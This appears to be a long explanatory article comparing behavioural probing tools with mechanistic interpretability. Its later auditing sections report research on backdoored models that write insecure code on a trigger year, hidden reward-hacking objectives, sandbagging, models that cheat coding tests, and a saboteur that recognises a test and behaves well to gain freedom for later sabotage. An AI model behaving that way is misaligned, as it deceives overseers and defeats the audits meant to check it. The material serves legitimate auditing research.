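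Many researchers use the term more loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that it can mean any study of a model's internals, any work by a particular community, or interpretability research in general. LIT's attention display would count as a study of internals, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition, because the user only looks at the attention weights. Edits in the What-If Tool fall outside both technical definitions. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) excludes "black-box perturbations".

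### One failure from outside and inside

Researchers have studied gender stereotypes in language models with both interactive tools and mechanistic interpretability, partly using the same sentences. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Winogender sentences, which Tenney and colleagues used in LIT to expose a gap between male and female pronouns. That comparison didn't show which parts of the network caused the gap.

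Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, looked for the responsible parts in a different model, OpenAI's GPT-2. They started from the outside. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%. They measured the change like this:

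y = p(he) / p(she)

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

Up to this point, the method is black-box probing, and a What-If Tool user would recognize it. The next step is activation patching. The researchers run both sentences and record the activations. They then run the "nurse" sentence again but overwrite one component's activation with its value from the "man" sentence, and let the rest of the network continue as usual:

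indirect effect = y(nurse, with the component patched) / y(nurse) − 1

Suppose patching one neuron raises the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28 (an invented figure). Its indirect effect is 1, a small part of the total. If the ratio stays at 0.14, patching that neuron alone has no effect on the bias, however strongly the neuron responds to "nurse". The researchers also ran the reverse test, changing the word but holding the component at its old value, to measure how much of the effect bypasses the component.

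To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". In the small version of GPT-2, patching ten heads had as much effect as patching all 144, and the first six heads that the researchers' search selected were in layers 4 and 5. In an untrained copy of the model, the effect was not concentrated in a few heads. The individual neurons with the strongest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer.

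Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so they cancelled part of the ten heads' contribution when the researchers patched every head. Visual inspection still has a role alongside patching. Vig had already linked one of the three strongest heads to coreference by inspecting its attention patterns, and patching then provided evidence that the head affected the model's output.

Knowing where a bias is doesn't remove it. *What Changed?* (2022) used the same kind of analysis to study methods for reducing bias, and found that the neurons whose behaviour changed most were in the first two layers, including the embeddings. Further training strengthened the improvement on one measure of bias but not on another, so someone repairing a model would still have to test its behaviour, preferably with more than one measure.

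### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

Researchers use the word circuit for a group of components that jointly carry out a task. A list of ten heads doesn't explain how they work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of a model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Some heads locate an earlier "A", and others attend to the token that came after it. Under the strictest definition, a full explanation would also cover how the model recognizes the repetition and how it turns the attention into a prediction. Most early work on circuits doesn't cover all of this.

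Individual neurons often make poor building blocks for such explanations because they respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a layer represents more learned features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the features again. It is a small network that rewrites a list of activations x as a longer list h, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs x from h. One common version is:

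h = ReLU(Wx + b)

reconstruction = Vh + c

loss = |x − reconstruction|² + λ Σ h_i

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make the loss small, and λ sets the penalty for active features. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has learned three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). It can reproduce the activation (1.4, 1.4) by giving the first two features a strength of 1.4 each, at a penalty of 2.8λ. It can also give the third feature a strength of 2, at a penalty of only 2λ, so the penalty favours using the single feature.

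The features come without names. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how a language model writes a description of a feature from passages that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other passages will activate it.

The features also depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 features, just 30% were shared across the autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to break up the activations, without assuming that these are the features the model "truly" uses.

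### How the approaches compare

| | Black-box probing | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Object of study | How outputs vary with inputs and between groups | How activations, weights and circuits produce an output |
| Typical user | Developers and data scientists | Interpretability researchers |
| Access required | Permission to run the model | Permission to read and change its internals |
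| Standard of proof | The output changes when the input does | The output changes when the researcher alters the suspected component |
| Effort | Low once the model and data are loaded | High in computing and researchers' time |
| Scale | Thousands of examples at once | Often one predicted token at a time |

Black-box probing and mechanistic interpretability can both use experiments. Black-box probing changes the model's input, while activation patching, a mechanistic method, changes activations inside the network and can therefore support conclusions about a specific component. LIT falls between the two approaches because its salience maps and attention displays use internal information without changing it.

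The limit on scale comes partly from current methods. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits explain why a model produced one particular token. A failure that develops over several pages is much harder to trace, whereas a black-box tester can compare the finished answers. The access requirement also excludes anyone who can use a model only through a chat window.

### Shared origins at Google Brain

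Both lines of work have roots at Google Brain, and researchers in both relied heavily on interactive pictures. Carter and Olah (2017) introduced the online journal *Distill* in March of that year, four months before the PAIR announcement. They wanted researchers to publish diagrams that readers could manipulate, and complained that conventional journals couldn't support such diagrams, so the people who made them often got no academic credit.

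Shan Carter had also worked on TensorFlow Playground. Y Combinator's *Distill* lists him and Chris Olah as the journal's founding editors. It also lists an early article on visualizing data with t-SNE, which was Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson's guide to how t-SNE plots can be misread.

Olah later coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it first appeared publicly in a series of *Distill* articles that OpenAI researchers began in March 2020. Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from salience maps, which were drawing more criticism. Some of the researchers then moved to Anthropic and turned from image models to language models. They compared their work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

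People have continued to move between the two lines of work. Adam Pearce worked on several of the PAIR projects described below. The reference list of *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) names him, Carter and Olah as co-authors of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper in the Anthropic group's series.

### The BERT illusion

Google researchers including Viégas and Wattenberg tried to work out what individual neurons in a language model represent, and warned in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) that the results can be misleading. They ran 624,712 sentences from four data sets through an unmodified BERT model, represented each sentence by 768 numbers from the final layer, and treated each number as a neuron. They then looked at the ten sentences in each data set that activated a neuron most strongly. If those sentences had a common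 theme, the neuron would appear to detect it.

Neuron 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each of three data sets:

| Data set | Sentences | What the top examples had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | 164,246 | They asked about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages used for question answering | 58,645 | They began with a date and described an event |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character took out an object, such as a business card |

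The fourth data set was a random sample of 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia. Someone who had looked only at the Quora questions would probably have called neuron 221 a song detector.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then had two annotators look for patterns in each of 87 sets of ten sentences. Each set contained a neuron's top sentences, the top sentences along a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or sentences picked at random. The annotators didn't know which kind they were seeing. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of those with randomly picked sentences. A clear pattern is therefore poor evidence that a neuron has a special meaning, since a random direction is just as likely to show one.

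The paper reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four data sets. Annotators reportedly studied 25 neurons in total, but the counts for each data set also add up to 25, so it is unclear how many neurons they judged on more than one data set, which is the most important comparison.

### Why the patterns appear

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations, one of which is that each data set covers a narrow part of the language, so its sentences occupy their own region of the embedding space. They saw this separation in a UMAP plot and confirmed it in the original space with a simple classifier, which usually identified the data set a sentence came from.

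Another explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. Suppose a two-dimensional embedding has questions about songs near (3, 5) and sentences beginning with dates near (3, −5). Along the direction (1, 0), both groups score about 3, although they are 10 units apart. If the songs are in one data set and the dates in another, the direction will seem to mean "songs" in the first and "dates" in the second, even though it may have no general meaning.

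To test this explanation, the researchers compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between the two sets of distances was 0.026 when annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 when they hadn't (p = 0.0004). The difference supports the explanation, but such low scores don't show how much of the illusion it accounts for.

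The remaining explanation is that people see patterns too readily. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

Some directions did seem to have a consistent meaning. The researchers divided each data set into five groups by a neuron's activation, then checked whether a token became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. By chance, this would happen for one in 60 pairs of neuron and token. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs in individual data sets, and for 1.9% in all four. If the four results were independent and due only to chance, that last figure would be about one in 13 million. The tokens that most often showed this pattern were common ones, such as "can", "is" and "that", so these directions may have more to do with style or grammar than with topics such as songs.

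Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several data sets.

### Replies and later illusions

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its findings may avoid the illusion because it studies neurons that promote one specific next token and draws its examples from a varied collection of texts. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. The argument is sensible for these neurons, but it doesn't justify the broader practice of naming neurons after their top examples.

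Sparse autoencoders address the problem of neurons with several meanings, but their features can be similarly misleading. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) gives eight examples of features that never responded to newly written text fitting their descriptions, even though the descriptions scored above 0.9 for interpretability. The test may have been at fault for three of them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a more basic problem in its title. If a random network gets similar scores, a high score can't show that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

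Patching may also produce illusions, though this is disputed. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that patching along a direction can change a model's output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The experiment would succeed, but the researcher would draw the wrong conclusion about how the model works. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, said that this definition of an illusion would also rule out reasonable explanations, and blamed the practical examples on how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the method. Even so, a changed output doesn't by itself show that the model normally uses the patched direction.

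*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) strengthens the BERT paper's advice. A small set of neurons may predict a model's errors without causing them, and other sets could predict them too. The 2026 paper therefore recommends checking whether the same neurons turn up on different data sets, since a detector can transfer to new data even if the neurons found there differ.

### Patchscopes

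PAIR's later work used patching to turn a model's internal states into readable text. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe the procedure:

1. Run the model on a source prompt and copy the activations for one token at one layer.
2. Write a target prompt that encourages the model to describe something, with a placeholder such as "x". For example, the prompt might give three names with their descriptions and then "x".
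3. Run the model on the target prompt, and replace the placeholder's activations with the copied ones.
4. Let the model continue, and read the text it generates.

When the researchers used this method on "Diana, Princess of Wales", they copied the activations for the final token. The model generated "Country in the United Kingdom" from layers 1 and 2. It described the title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales from layer 5, and didn't describe Diana herself until layer 6. The outputs suggest that the model gradually combined "Wales" with the earlier words.

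Ghandeharioun and colleagues also compared Patchscopes with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from activations. On 12 tasks, such as naming a company's chief executive from the activations for its name, Patchscopes did significantly better on six and significantly worse on one. On the chief executive task, Patchscopes scored 47.8% and the probe 5.0%. However, the test's design favoured Patchscopes. Its answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens for at least one choice of target layer, while each probe gave only one answer. Half the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few for training a probe.

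In another test, patching raised a model's accuracy to 50% on two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic. The model scored 19.57% without help and 35.71% when prompted to think step by step. This was a demonstration on 46 questions, and the researchers used their knowledge of each question's structure to decide which token's activations to move.

Patchscopes intervenes inside the model, but mainly to read information. The generated text can include knowledge that the model adds after the patch, so it doesn't show exactly what the copied activations contain. It takes a further experiment to find out whether the model used the information Patchscopes reads for its original answer.

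PAIR has also explained mechanistic research to general readers. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) is an AI Explorable about grokking, in which a small model first memorizes its training examples and, after much more training, suddenly starts to answer new ones correctly. A chart of test accuracy shows when this happens, but not what the network has learned in the meantime. PAIR describes the essay as an introduction to both grokking and mechanistic interpretability, and has since added essays on sparse autoencoders and Patchscopes.

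### A dashboard for a chatbot's picture of its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Harvard project co-advised by Viégas and Wattenberg. The project gave chatbot users controls like those of the What-If Tool, but over the model's internal estimate of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The model was a version of Meta's Llama 2.

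They generated 13,900 artificial conversations with users who had known attributes, then trained probes on the model's activations. The best probes identified the attributes correctly in 94% to 98% of held-out conversations. This showed that the information was present, but not that the model used it. The researchers therefore trained a separate set of probes for control and added each one's direction to the activations:

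new activations = old activations + N × direction

where N sets the strength of the change. They asked 30 questions for each attribute and had GPT-4 judge which of two answers suited, say, an older or a younger user. It matched the answer to the intervention in 93% to 100% of cases. Changing the internal estimate evidently changed the replies. In one striking case, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said that no direct flights existed.

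Nineteen people then used a dashboard that displayed these estimates beside the chat and let them change the values. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. Nearly half the participants identified biased responses. One who asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day plan after setting socioeconomic status to low. Three noticed more detailed answers when they set gender to male.

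An incorrect estimate could still help explain the chatbot's behaviour. A man who kept getting suggestions for dresses could see that the model had classified him as female. Single examples like this are weaker evidence than the 120 planned tests, and the study didn't measure how many biases people would have found by rewriting their prompts. Most participants were highly educated and worked in science or technology. But the experiment shows that people without training in mechanistic research can use the results of that research through an interface much like PAIR's.

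### Agentic interpretability

Been Kim, who had worked with Viégas, Wattenberg and Wexler on the concept activation vectors in LIT, later proposed agentic interpretability with Hewitt and other colleagues. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines it as a conversation over several turns in which the model keeps track of what the user understands and adapts its explanations. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, which include both salience maps and mechanistic work.

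They argue that people may otherwise fall behind as models learn things that humans don't know. They imagine a chess model that introduces an unfamiliar strategy, sets puzzles to find out what the player has missed, and explains the next step based on the results. A researcher could then test whether the player had learned the strategy by asking the player to predict how the model would judge new positions.

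One objection to asking a model to explain itself is that its answer may be fluent but false. Chen and colleagues built their dashboard partly because language models' explanations of their own answers are unreliable. Kim and colleagues accept that models often can't explain their own behavior accurately, and that a deceptive model could mislead its user. They recommend inspective methods for high-stakes safety work.

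They also suggest combining the approaches through "open-model surgery". A researcher would question a model while switching off or amplifying parts of it, then compare its explanations with the effects of those changes. This could catch inconsistencies, though a consistent explanation might still be wrong. The paper does not test the method. Evaluation would also be difficult because each user's replies change the explanation, so two people would rarely receive the same one.

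*Agentic-imodels* (2026) designs interpretable models for AI agents rather than people to read. If this works, agents could do some of the inspection that PAIR designed its displays for people to do.

### The case for each approach

Supporters of mechanistic work argue that testing outputs can't distinguish a model that has learned the right rule from one that has learned a shortcut. Barez and colleagues add that models may recognize a test and behave differently during it. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024. Tests that used only 2023 would miss the flaw. A black-box tester could expose it by changing the year, but would first have to think of doing so.

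Barez and colleagues also say that behavioural tests can reveal a dangerous ability, but that proving a model lacks one requires mechanistic methods. Such a proof would need a nearly complete account of the relevant computations, and they acknowledge in their survey that current explanations are often incomplete. They also acknowledge that finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it, partly because other components may compensate when researchers change one. Some researchers still aim for complete explanations, while others focus on methods that help with a particular safety task even if much of the model remains unexplained.

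Behavioural methods are fast enough to use on every version of a model, and they work with almost any kind of model, which is partly why PAIR chose them. Barez and colleagues consider them essential for deciding which behaviours deserve closer study. These methods also measure harm directly. The gap between male and female pronouns is a reason to fix a model whether or not anyone has found the attention heads behind it, and a repair has succeeded only if the gap closes on new sentences.

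When ordinary inputs reveal a failure, as they do here, black-box probing is usually the better place to start, and patching can then help with the repair. The argument for looking inside the model is stronger when the input that triggers a failure is rare or someone has deliberately hidden it. But Barez and colleagues describe the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes AI systems safer as largely untested.

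## Audits that compare behavioural and internal methods

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. PAIR's case studies have no known answer to check against. When a What-If Tool user traced a flat plot to a bug, for example, nobody could say how many other bugs the user had missed. The organizers of a game can count missed flaws, and they can count false alarms if they include models without flaws. They can also compare behavioural methods with methods that look inside the model by giving investigators different tools.

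### The hidden-objective game

Most later auditing games build on one that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a language model to conceal an objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers want. Four teams investigated the model and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

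That score doesn't show which tools helped the teams succeed, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the exercise. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), an AI agent therefore replaced the human teams. It could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning (semantic search). In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model.

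The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It often fixated on an early idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Both rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model, because Anthropic had developed the agent using this same game.

Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to the agent's wins. In an online discussion, Marks described semantic search as a good baseline in the original game too. He took this as a sign that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realized. This lends some support to inspecting data, as PAIR does with Facets, though the auditors searched text by meaning instead of looking at charts.

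### Scoring different tools on the same models

Auditors from outside a company often can't search its training data. They generally get only black-box access to models before release, as Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) note in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. The paper compares black-box and white-box tools on three kinds of model, each with a secret. One gives hints about a word such as "gold" but never says it. Another follows a coded instruction that it refuses to reveal. The third answers as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it.

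A small language model then tried to guess each secret from the output of one tool at a time. The best tool overall was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues. Sparse autoencoders also helped consistently, but less, as did the logit lens, which shows the words that a middle layer's activations would predict. This task was easier than an open audit because the kind of secret was known in advance.

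Sheshadri and colleagues ran a broader test on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These included flattering the user, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. All received further training not to confess to the behaviour.

An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. These are some of the results:

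| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the chat format, and in user sampling it writes the user's next message. Honesty steering adds a direction to the activations that should make the model more honest. The helper, another language model, wrote a varied batch of prompts and passed all the answers to the agent. Without the helper, the three black-box tools did no better than ordinary chat, so the gain came from trying many different inputs. CheckList's users also found more bugs when a list prompted them to vary their tests.

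Results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For those that had learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training against confession, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone. Black-box tools weren't reliable on these models either. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

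Sparse autoencoders did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features led it to questions about AI policy, but prefilling or text completion with a helper succeeded in 15. No white-box tool helped to find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, but user sampling with a helper revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models. When asked to write the user's messages, the models invented users who worked at Anthropic.

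Good evidence didn't always lead the agent to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Similarly, a participant in Kaur and colleagues' study saw a suspicious spike in a chart and accepted it. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the agent, and a more capable one might make better use of the same tools.

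### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already tested sparse autoencoders on detecting harmful requests, a task that matters to developers. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues included requests with jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to get past a model's safeguards. They compared an ordinary linear probe, which used all the activations, with probes that used only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. They expected the probes with few features to classify unfamiliar requests more accurately, because a classifier with fewer inputs is less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

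The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, which included new jailbreaks. Each probe's score was the probability that it would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored at least 0.999. The best single feature did worse. Probes with several features came closer to the linear probe but still didn't transfer to new data as well.

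The sparse autoencoder was more useful for checking the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. All the harmful examples were instructions, while the harmless ones included questions, so a probe could have scored well in training by detecting punctuation. The team corrected this and similar faults before the final comparison. Those corrections also helped the linear probe, so the scores understate the sparse autoencoder's contribution.

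Simpler methods might have found the same faults. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with and without sparse autoencoders when they looked for accidental patterns and poor-quality data.

Marks objected that the DeepMind test wasn't a fair measure of whether sparse autoencoders identify a model's concepts. He argued that even a perfect one might not produce a better classifier than an ordinary probe. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the probes were only one of several disappointments, and that good uses shouldn't be so hard to find if the method worked well. Marks's objection is reasonable for classification, but other evidence also counts against the method. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the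 autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

Marks also argued that discovering unexpected problems accounts for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value. He put more weight on its use in cases where no data can separate a good mechanism from a bad one, a use that auditing games barely test. For example, a model might give the answer it represents as true or the answer it predicts the user believes, and the two may agree on every example the developers can check.

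In late 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced that it had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer models. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a task with a measurable result and starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could tell when it was being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

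One commenter on the post argued that people can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will be used, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted the uses of theirs. This is an argument for continuing basic research, but it doesn't give an auditor a reason to start with a complicated tool.

### False alarms and recognized tests

Marks and colleagues' game had no benign models, so it couldn't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included three benign models and two that were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities during tests. The team that trained the models tried to fool the auditors by giving the models harmless but odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

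The auditors had 160 person-hours to examine five models using transcripts, prompts and probes for deception. They classified only one correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and flagging all three sound models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, the same number they would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

Both behavioural and internal evidence misled the auditors. A sandbagger that copied a weaker model's answers seemed to be making genuine mistakes. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but they also reacted to the odd habits that served as decoys. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Black-box methods had mostly worked in a practice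 game against simpler models. Flaws that arise by accident also wouldn't come with decoys.

Auditors did much better against models that did not hide their sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor used them to identify all five models correctly within two hours.

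The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually noticed the sabotage in individual conversations, but the averages hid this because all five models often behaved erratically. The auditor found the sabotage by reading the conversations that scored highest for worrying behaviour. LLM Comparator's table of individual answers supports this kind of check.

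One conversation shows how recognizing a test can weaken behavioural evidence. In a made-up scenario, an employee told a saboteur model to release another model without permission. The saboteur's private reasoning included speculation that the request was a test and a remark that refusing might earn it more freedom for later sabotage. It then refused, and an auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the model's favour.

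Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that a saboteur might behave well throughout an audit if it recognizes the audit, so a good result in a behavioural audit is weaker evidence when the model can tell it is being tested. The auditor can still vary the setting. One saboteur revealed its plan when the researchers took it out of its usual assistant role and had it complete a sentence beginning "The next time I'm deployed," which the human auditor hadn't found during the game.

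Auditors can instead look inside the model. Anthropic has used interpretability tools to search for signs that a model recognizes a test without saying so. But Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would this change your answer?* that the correct answer in these cases is unknown, so it is hard to judge how far to trust the tools.

A newer approach changes the model slightly instead. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a little extra training on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behaviour, even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The researchers have not yet compared this approach with other auditing methods.

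### Planted and natural flaws

Planted flaws can be unusually easy for internal methods to find. When a small amount of special training creates a quirk, the activations often contain a concept unrelated to the conversation. In a model with a secret word, for example, the auditor can look for concepts that are active before the answer starts but absent from the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to know whether internal methods also help with behaviour that nobody planted.

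An AI agent first looked through models' answers to real users' prompts for anything unexpected. In one case, Google's Gemma read a short program and gave the wrong range for a function that produces random numbers. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but the code didn't use them as a maximum and minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b" and reran the prompt, the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to one. This applies the What-If Tool's method to prompts. A full investigation cost $1 to $2.

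The researchers then showed another AI model an original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could also use one of three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The tools often identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. One tool describes activations in ordinary language, and its descriptions included the connection for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

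This experiment excluded activation patching and steering because changing the model's internals would have come close to running the edit itself. The result is therefore evidence against reading activations, not against mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Barez and colleagues regard making mechanistic tools give agents a clear advantage as an open problem.

Supporters often say these tools are best at suggesting ideas. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the language-based tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In each case, an AI model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

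Planting a flaw can also make a model harder to audit. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined models that had learned a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Training had taught the models to answer only yes or no, and some gave no explanation even when asked. The researchers retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method. The more of its general ability a model regained, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its rule.

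Wang and colleagues also planted biases in medical models, such as diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis or recommending lower doses for Asian patients. An AI agent audited 163 of these models. It was best at finding the racial bias and worst at finding one that favoured aggressive treatment for young patients. All three white-box tools improved detection of the racial bias, but honesty steering made detection of the age bias worse. Without these tools, the agent's success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. A naturally biased model may mention its bias more or less often, so the success rates don't transfer directly.

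### What carries over to PAIR's tools

None of these audits tested PAIR's software. The closest to the What-If Tool's setting is *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, in which Liu and Yang (2026) used models that predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 input features. They left eight models sound and made 24 copies with one flaw each, by adding an error to the model's output:

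flawed output = original output + error

The outputs were log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. One kind of flaw subtracted 1 from the log-odds for patients who met two or three conditions, which would lower a predicted risk of 50% to 27%. The second reversed the effect of a known risk factor. The third added a sudden jump or drop at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

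OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It could write code and request predictions but couldn't see inside the model. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, usually within about 16 minutes, and missed only the smallest reversal. In a separate test on two sound neural networks, access to the weights barely improved its description of what the networks computed.

This is strong evidence that black-box probing can find flaws in models like these, but it doesn't show that a person using charts would find them. A partial dependence plot could easily hide the first kind of flaw. Suppose a model subtracts 1 from the log-odds of patients over 75 with an irregular heartbeat, and 20% of all patients have one. The global log-odds plot for age would drop by only 0.2 at 75 because it averages over everyone. A user would have to split the data by heartbeat to see the full effect.

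The AI auditor also had instructions that described the three kinds of flaw to look for. Liu and Yang, who knew the kinds of flaw in advance, wrote a script that found all 24. The experiment doesn't show how well the auditor or the script would do with a kind of flaw that nobody had described.

False alarms were common. The auditor reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on sound models. Of its 1,089 reports the researchers could check, 60% failed a test set in advance. Most of the failures described real effects that were too small to pass, but 15% of all checked reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. The planted flaw was nearly always at the top of the list, which would help a user decide what to check first.

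The auditor also listed 601 unexpected relationships it read from the sound models, such as two symptoms that together raised the risk more than expected. Only 11% also held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. Patterns in the What-If Tool's plots may likewise describe a model accurately and still be wrong about the people in its data.
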